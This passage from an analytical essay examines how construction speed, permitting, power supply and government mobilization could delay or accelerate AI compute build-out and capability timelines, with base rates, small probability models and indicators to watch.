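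The scenario's million robots could include machines other than humanoids. The world already makes nearly 3 million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. A forecaster should therefore ask what the million robots can do, because simple carts and fixed arms would be far easier to make than machines that can replace an electrician.

### AI in permitting, licensing and construction so far

Companies and governments have announced many AI tools for permits since 2025, but there is little public evidence that whole projects finish sooner. In April 2025, California announced that Los Angeles would get software from Archistar to check plans for rebuilding homes destroyed by wildfire against building codes. Supporters said it could cut a wait of weeks or months to hours or days. The software helps applicants find mistakes before they submit a plan, but city staff still have to approve the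 plan.

Nuclear licensing suits AI because applications run to thousands of pages and repeat much of the same material. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to assemble engineering and safety reports for reactor applications, with people checking the results. In early 2026, the Department of Energy reported that, in a test, software from the startup Everstar turned an existing safety analysis into a licensing document of about 200 pages in one day. The department said this would normally take a team four to six weeks.

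That measurement is useful, but it covers drafting rather than licensing. Vogtle took about 15 years from contract to operation, so saving six weeks would shorten it by less than 1 percent. If AI cut the writing of a whole application from a year to a month, the saving would be about 6 percent, assuming no other work could proceed in the meantime. Microsoft has also said that its software reduced the time that Aalo, one of the test reactor companies, spends on permitting by 92 percent. Microsoft sells the software, and the figure doesn't measure how much earlier the reactor started.

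Regulators finished their safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming plant early, but probably more because of pressure from Congress and the White House than because of AI.

Evidence on construction also comes mostly from sellers. ALICE Technologies, which makes scheduling software, says its customers shorten projects by 17 percent on average. That would be a speedup of 1.2 if its customers are typical and would not have found the same savings themselves. The energy company AES says its Maximo robot can install solar panels in about half the usual time. Solar farms suit robots because the work involves repeating one task thousands of times on open ground. Wiring a fab or repairing a reactor weld is much harder to automate.

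These early tools are the only real evidence on p, though they don't set a limit on what superintelligence could do. So far they mostly affect steps that were never the main cause of delay. AI can also help people who oppose construction. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to write residents' objections to planning applications. If objections become much easier to write and officials have to answer each one, approval could take longer unless the officials use AI as well.

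### What AI can't shorten by itself

Some construction delays are physical. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the hardening of concrete, the drying of furnace linings and the gradual improvement of a new chip line as limits that AI can't remove. The first two take days or weeks. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, but they can often load it earlier, and builders can often avoid the wait by using steel or casting sections elsewhere. Construction could therefore be much faster than it is today despite these limits, except perhaps for chip factories.

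Equipment queues cause longer delays. Most of the wait for a transformer is spent behind other customers' orders, so AI can't shorten it by planning better, although it could help manufacturers increase output. A government priority order works well for one data center but would help much less in an industrial explosion, when thousands of new factories would all need transformers at once.

Other delays exist because the law gives people time to respond. American agencies usually allow the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and a final regulation normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. AI could summarize a million comments overnight, but it can't shorten the comment period. A government can often skip these steps by declaring an emergency. That is a political decision, and a court could disagree and stop the work.

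Votes and consent are harder to speed up. A county board can refuse a data center no matter how good the application is, and a foreign government can refuse to export a machine. AI could find a better offer for either of them or argue the case more persuasively, but someone with the authority to agree would still have to do so.

### Would governments sweep the rules away?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI methods to improve quickly but organizations to adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes could kill people. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came around 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their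 buildings and retrained their workers. On their view, a reactor builder might have a perfect AI safety analysis and still wait years for a regulator to trust it.

Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite. If rapid automation lets the economy grow by 50 percent a year and cautious automation by only 25 percent, a country that delays for more than a year or so falls dangerously far behind its rival. Leaders would therefore waive the rules, and a superintelligence more persuasive than any human politician would help them do it.

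Binder makes a similar case without assuming superintelligence, arguing that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if one country bans them, another will gain a much larger industrial base. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an intelligence explosion involving the whole industrial economy could favor countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

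The competition argument is good evidence that somebody would build, but weaker evidence that a particular government would build on time. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. But he also points out in the same article that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, so a two-year delay could decide the outcome of a race.

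The normal technology view is also incomplete because its historical examples are mostly of companies adopting a tool for profit, with no deadline. Governments have moved much faster when they feared losing a war, as at Hanford. The analogy with electricity is also weaker if AI can redesign factories, since electrification was slow partly because people had to work out new factory layouts.

In 2005 the US Congress allowed the homeland security secretary to waive any law that would slow the construction of border barriers, including environmental laws. The waiver removed most of the legal obstacles on federal land, but not private landowners' constitutional rights. Between 2017 and January 2021 the government built about 450 miles of barriers, most of it replacing older ones. Progress was slow in parts of Texas where the land was privately owned, because the government still had to acquire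 it and pay compensation.

Recent American politics offers evidence for both views. The federal government approved test reactors in months and passed a permitting law, while dozens of communities adopted moratoria on data centers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially, even if AI research accelerates. In a clear emergency, military rivalry would probably lead the federal government to remove many of its rules within months. Local opposition could grow at the same time, particularly if AI was putting people out of work. A government could override much of that opposition on federal land or in a special zone, but it would still depend on power lines, suppliers and workers outside those areas.

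## Putting construction delay into a forecast

Four existing models have an input that stands in for building speed, but none has a separate number for how well a government performs. A forecaster who expects construction to slow an AI takeoff can add one with a little arithmetic. If the world's AI chips came online a year late, AI capabilities would probably arrive two months to a year late. If robot factories and power plants opened a year late, their output would start a full year late.

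### Where delay would enter existing models

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, released the *AI Futures Model*, a new model of timelines and takeoff, in December 2025. Its inputs include projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff at each date. These help determine how soon AI can replace the company's programmers, then its researchers, and finally outperform people at almost everything. The computing projection serves as a proxy for construction speed. Government performance doesn't affect that projection, so a forecaster who expects unusually fast or slow construction has to change it by hand.

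The new model's median date for a superhuman coder is about five years later than the old model's. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for roughly one of those years. Another year comes from counting the chips needed for experiments, which the old model ignored.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip production and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, thinks a year might be long enough for this to matter. Partly for that reason, he puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60 percent, compared with 43 percent in the model. Leaving out construction can therefore make a takeoff look too slow as well as too fast.

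The AI Futures Project updated its timelines in April and August 2026. The August update added methods that use revenue and the speedup programmers get from AI to forecast when AI will automate coding. These methods are more relevant to when a takeoff starts than to how fast construction can proceed.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, gives a median estimate of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Progress depends on the quality of AI software multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys and by spending on the largest training run. The model represents building speed mainly through worldwide spending on AI chips, which it assumes will double about every three years once investors and governments take AI seriously. Davidson based that rate on recent chip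 revenue, the time it takes to build a fab and the growth of munitions production in wartime. A more capable government could raise the rate, but the model doesn't separate the government's contribution from industry's.

The Full Takeoff Model also includes a delay between designing a chip and producing it. The default is one year, and the pessimistic setting of 2.5 years allows for building a new fab. The model has no such delay for other factories. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, output in each time step determines how much capital is available in the next.

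Chip production isn't on Davidson's list of the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, and a simplified version of the model shows why. Without help from AI, the software-adjusted size of the largest training run grows by about 0.4 factors of ten a year, and growth in chip spending accounts for only 0.1 of that. If spending doubled every six years instead of every three, growth would fall to 0.35, and a thousandfold increase would take 8.6 years instead of 7.5. A company can also enlarge its training runs for a while by taking a bigger share of existing chips.

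The build-out has been faster than Davidson expected. The model's initial rates for chip spending and price-performance imply that the computing power sold each year grows about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), links investment in chips and research to the share of work that AI can automate, and then to economic output, which pays for more investment. The model represents limits on building speed with adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive, so doubling the stock of chips in one year costs more than doubling it in four. Users can lower these costs to represent a government that builds well.

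However, an adjustment cost makes rapid investment more expensive without imposing a wait. If the expected returns are high enough, an investor in the model will pay almost any price for speed, but in reality no payment today would get a new fab running next month. *GATE* also assumes that a single benevolent planner controls all investment, so nobody has to negotiate a permit or wait for a subsidy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls one of the model's results dubious, namely that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI now. It adds that *GATE* doesn't explicitly model steps that must happen in sequence.

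The same article suggests a more useful input, a lead time that grows with the size of the project:

| What the AI company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
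| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the size of a computing cluster adds roughly a year to its lead time. Investors also want to see returns from one build before they fund the next, so the delays accumulate. On current trends a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would postpone it to about 2035. It concedes that a crash program could shorten lead times and that each tenfold step might add as little as four months. A forecaster could use a year per step for normal times and four months for an emergency, which would make government performance a separate parameter in the forecast.

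Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, come closest to modeling state execution capacity directly. They suppose that the US government pools the country's AI chips and spends the same share of GDP as the Apollo program at its peak, about $244 billion a year. They conclude that the project could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. It would need 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 GW of power in one place.

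This estimate uses the date when power becomes available as a proxy for building speed, and government performance determines that date. Power plants above 3 GW have taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho expect a determined government to avoid that wait by concentrating in one area the gas plants already planned for 2027, or by taking electricity from existing plants near a site such as Abilene. They assume funding and political support, so the result is close to a best case.

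Two of their assumptions about power look too generous. They assume the government can use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity, but the act no longer allows this, so the government would need another law. They also assume that chips need only about 270 watts each on average. At the 550 watts in AI 2027's compute forecast, the project would need about 15 GW, well above the 8.8 GW of new gas capacity they point to. Their estimate for pooling chips is more robust. Putting the country's existing chips under one organization would bring progress forward by about a year without any new construction.

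### Base rates from past megaprojects

Unlike these models, reference-class forecasting begins with how late real projects finished. The forecaster collects the records of similar projects, works out how far they missed their original estimates, and adjusts the new project's estimate by the same amount before considering what makes it different. Britain's transport department adopted the method for budgets in 2004. Planners who wanted an 80 percent chance of keeping a rail project within budget had to add 57 percent to their cost estimate.

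Bent Flyvbjerg, who developed the British method, has assembled the best-known data. *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. The results vary enormously by type of project:

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget | Average overrun in that group |
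|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Defense | 53% | 21% | 253% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% | 14% | 109% |
| Power lines | 8% | 4% | 166% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

These figures are for cost overruns, but a takeoff forecast needs data on delays. The two tend to occur together but differ in size. In a 2014 study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and colleagues at Oxford found that costs were 96 percent over budget on average, while construction took 44 percent longer than planned. A forecaster who applied the cost percentages to a schedule would probably overstate the delay.

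The last two columns of the table show the long tails. Most information technology projects run less than 50 percent over budget, but the other 18 percent cost more than five times their budgets on average, so the typical project is a poor guide to the average. Suppose ten data centers of equal size are each due to open in 18 months, eight do, and the other two take 54 months. The median is 18 months, but the mean is about 25. A country that needs as much computing power as possible from all ten would have 80 percent of it on time, but a government that had put its whole project in one of the sites would face a one in five chance of waiting three more years.

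The database is large, but it isn't a random sample, because Flyvbjerg's team includes projects whose records it can obtain. The team hasn't published the full data, so other researchers can't check how it measured each overrun. Projects that attracted an audit may have gone worse than most. But abandoned projects such as the V.C. Summer reactors have no final cost, and leaving them out would make the record look better than it is.

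Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction management, argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's team exaggerates overruns in transport projects. The team measures overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build, and they are smaller when measured from the contract price, after the design has settled. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the decision is the right starting point because that is when somebody relies on the estimate. They are right for a takeoff forecast, since a scenario also measures time from the government's decision. The objections about selection are harder to answer.

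The table has no row for AI data centers, which combine a building, a computer system and often a small power plant. The averages for those three categories run from 16 to 73 percent, so the choice of category matters more than how precise any one figure is. Timing a dozen recent data centers from decision to first operation would give a better central estimate. Flyvbjerg's data are most useful as a reminder to allow for extreme overruns.

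### A small model of one site

An AI site needs chips, power, a finished building and, for a sensitive project, adequate security. It can open only when the last of these is ready:

opening date = latest of (chips, power, building, security)

Suppose a site needs four parts to open, and each has a 70 percent chance of being ready by the promised date. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent. For the site to have a 70 percent chance of opening on time, each part would need a 91 percent chance of being ready.

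The average delay grows in the same way. If every part that misses its date is 12 months late, each part is 3.6 months late on average. The site is late whenever at least one part is, which happens 76 percent of the time, so its average delay is about 9 months. A forecaster who looks up typical delays for power, chips and buildings separately and uses the longest will be too optimistic.

The four dates are probably not independent. A good manager or a government emergency would help all of them, and a shortage of electricians would hurt both the building and its power supply. Suppose there is an even chance that the project is well run, which gives each part a 90 percent chance of being on time, and otherwise each has only a 50 percent chance. The average for each part is still 70 percent, but the chance that all four are on time rises to 36 percent:

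0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.36

If each part of a site has a 70 percent chance and the parts always succeed or fail together, the chance for the whole site is also 70 percent. It can fall below 24 percent if speeding up one part slows another, for example because the contractor moves crews from the building to the substation. Shared causes probably matter more than such trade-offs, so 30 to 50 percent would be a reasonable range for the site.

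When a site is late, its owner can send the chips to another data center, if one has spare power. A delay at one site therefore affects national computing capacity less than it affects the project, unless the whole industry faces the shortage that caused it.

### A one-year slip in AI 2027

AI 2027's compute forecast projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later. If every addition came online a year late, the stock at the end of 2027 would be 40 million, or 60 percent less than forecast. At the same growth rate, a six-month delay would leave 63 million and a three-month delay 80 million.

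A full year's delay everywhere is a severe test and not the most likely outcome. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about as fast as the forecast requires, though sales figures don't show when buyers switched the chips on.

To estimate how much the shortfall would delay AI itself, a forecaster needs a model of how capabilities depend on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides one. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes successfully 50% of the time. The research organization METR found that this time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

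In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates over the period, and from this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon. When they add research staff to the model and hiring continues at its past rate, halving compute growth cuts the time horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50.

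They checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the amount of training differs. Their estimate implies that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fits both families well. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains show signs of leveling off at the top.

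These results give a range of delays for AI 2027's shortfall, which is a factor of 2.5:

| What the shortfall affects | Time horizon doubles every 7 months | Time horizon doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 4 months | 2 months |
| Training runs and experiments | 9 months | 5 months |

The first row assumes that algorithms keep improving on schedule. With 2.5 times less training compute, the time horizon is about 1.5 times shorter, or 0.6 of a doubling. The second row assumes that algorithms fall behind as well. OpenAI's compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so 2.5 times less compute eventually makes the time horizon 2.5 times shorter, or 1.3 doublings. The four-month column uses the faster trend that the AI Futures Project sees in the period since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning.

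The delay would reach 12 months if the time horizon grew only as fast as the forecast's chip stock, 2.5-fold a year. As a rule of thumb, each month of construction delay sets AI progress back by about a week to a month.

### Slower growth and bigger shares

A permanent fall in the growth rate of compute delays AI capabilities far more than a single construction delay does. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, which keeps growing at about the past rate until 2028 and then slows. On that projection, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay for those tasks is seven years. If each increase in compute also brings smaller gains than the last, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

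Late data centers mostly postpone growth in computing capacity, because the chips already exist and the sites eventually open. A shortage of fabs or lithography machines lowers the growth rate itself. In the compute forecast for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, growth in the world's AI computing capacity slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of lithography. For a forecast that runs into the 2030s, chip-making capacity is therefore likely to matter more than the speed of any government's data center program.

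The leading company could also avoid the shortage by taking chips from others. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the government raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. Half of 40 million is 20 million, the same as a fifth of 100 million, so the transfer would offset OpenBrain's entire one-year delay. A government can redirect chips within weeks if it has the legal authority. That authority may matter more to the leading project's progress over the next year than the ability to build quickly.

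All these delays apply to the period before a software-only takeoff. Whitfill and colleagues rule out such a takeoff by assuming that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. If one did happen, delays before it would still postpone its start, but delays after it began would matter much less.

### Normal and mobilized distributions

Base rates may overstate how long a government would take to build in an emergency. Hanford and Operation Warp Speed support this objection, and Flyvbjerg's data come mostly from projects built without that urgency. A single distribution that mixes the two kinds of project would give durations that are too short for peacetime and too long for a crisis. It is better to estimate separate distributions for ordinary and mobilized construction, along with the probability that the government mobilizes.

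The table gives starting values for each. These are judgments based on recent projects and proposals for each type of facility, not statistical estimates. They leave out any speedup from advanced AI. The ranges, measured from the decision to build, are meant to cover 80 percent of outcomes.

| Project | Normal median and range | Mobilized median and range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW data center with on-site power | 24 months (15–42) | 14 months (10–28) |
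| Advanced fab on a new site, to volume production | 4.5 years (3.5–8) | 3 years (2.3–5) |
| SL5 campus that trains models | 4 years (3–7) | 2.5 years (1.7–4.5) |
| Large nuclear reactor | 12 years (9–17) | 7 years (5–12) |

The ranges extend further on the slow side because projects can run several years late but can't finish several years early. The mobilized column still has a long tail because emergency projects can fail, as the one at Emergent BioSolutions did.

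For a given deadline, the forecaster then takes a weighted average:

chance of opening by the deadline = m × mobilized chance + (1 − m) × normal chance

Here m is the probability that the government mobilizes in time. With the values in the table, a 1 GW data center has roughly a 70 percent chance of opening within 18 months if the government mobilizes and 20 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 35 percent if m is 30 percent, and 50 percent if m is 60 percent. For short deadlines, the political forecast can therefore matter as much as the engineering one.

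If a scenario's timeline starts when leaders become alarmed rather than when they approve a project, a forecaster should add the wait for a contract. That wait was about two months for Pfizer's vaccine and more than two years for the first CHIPS Act award.

The mobilized figures also apply only to the few projects at the front of the queue. If ten data centers had the same priority, most would take longer than the table suggests, and other projects would probably be slower than normal.

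### The state's share of the schedule

Another objection is that private companies do most of the building, so the state's performance may hardly matter. For many sites, such as xAI's first one in Memphis, this is correct. The solution is to give the state's part of the schedule its own weight:

duration = D × (1 − w + w × k)

D is the expected duration, w is the share of the critical path that the government controls, and k is how long that share takes relative to normal, so 0.5 means half as long and 2 means twice as long.

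Suppose a private data center is due to take 24 months, and permits and other government approvals make up a quarter of its critical path. A government that does its part in half the time saves 3 months, and one that takes twice as long adds 6. For a government-owned secure campus that takes 36 months, the government's share of the critical path, w, might be 0.75. Halving the government's time would then save 13.5 months, and doubling it would add 27. State execution capacity is therefore a minor input for ordinary data centers and probably the most important one for secure government sites.

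For data centers, the delay that governments cause comes mostly from electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the wait for power affects investors' returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do, and that projects can get stuck in permitting and grid connection queues. Anthropic has asked the US government for faster permits, new power lines for training sites and quicker grid connections. IFP points out that slow permitting also makes completion dates less certain. Forecasts for a government with unpredictable procedures should therefore have a wider distribution of completion dates as well as a later median.

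To estimate w for a project, a forecaster can count the months in its schedule when the next step depends on an official decision. Such months made up a large part of the delay at Micron's New York fab and almost none of it at Intel's Ohio fab, which lacked customers. A government promise to buy Intel's chips would have been a decision about policy and money, so it doesn't belong in w.

The share can also change during a project. If a government takes over a private company's data center, it gains the power to speed up approvals but adds its own procurement rules, security checks and clearances. In that case w should rise from the date of the takeover, and k could be above or below 1.

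### Indicators that would change the estimate

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance and tying them to things outsiders can observe. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. Much of the evidence on construction is public, including the satellite images and permits that Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes.

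The thresholds in this table are judgments, but a forecaster who writes them down beforehand will find it harder to explain away bad news:

| Indicator | Latest reading or plan | Evidence for slower building | Evidence for faster building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Growing about 2.5-fold a year | Less than doubles in a year | More than triples in a year |
| Wait for a large power transformer | About 30 months in 2025 | More than 36 months | Less than 18 months |
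| Data centers on Department of Energy land | Goal of operation by the end of 2027 | None running by mid-2028 | At least one running on time |
| PJM's combined review of power plants and large users | One-year review proposed in November 2026 | No working process by the end of 2027 | First projects approved within a year of applying |
| TSMC's third Arizona fab | First tools due in September 2027 | Tools arrive in 2028 | Volume production within a year of the tools |
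| SL5 data center for running models | Prototype still to be built | No prototype by the end of 2028 | A prototype that withstands expert attackers |

Forecasters should read chip sales together with evidence about power. If sales keep growing while satellite images show new data center halls without working cooling or substations, the constraint has moved from the fabs to the data center sites. Forecasters should then lengthen their time estimates for power and buildings and keep the chip dates unchanged.

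The Department of Energy's goal of having a data center running on federal land by the end of 2027 is probably the most direct test of whether the government can build at mobilized speed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it can. If it can, the chance of meeting the goal is, say, 60 percent, and if it can't, 20 percent. Meeting the goal would raise the forecaster's estimate that the government can build at that speed from 30 to 56 percent, and missing it would lower that estimate to about 18 percent. Success would count for less if the data center were small or used an existing building.

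Other signs that mobilization had started would include a DX rating for an AI construction program, a government guarantee to buy transformers or turbines for several years, and orders that cut other customers' electricity or chip supplies. Each of these burdens somebody, so a government is unlikely to do it for show. An executive order with an ambitious deadline is weaker evidence until funding and equipment orders follow.
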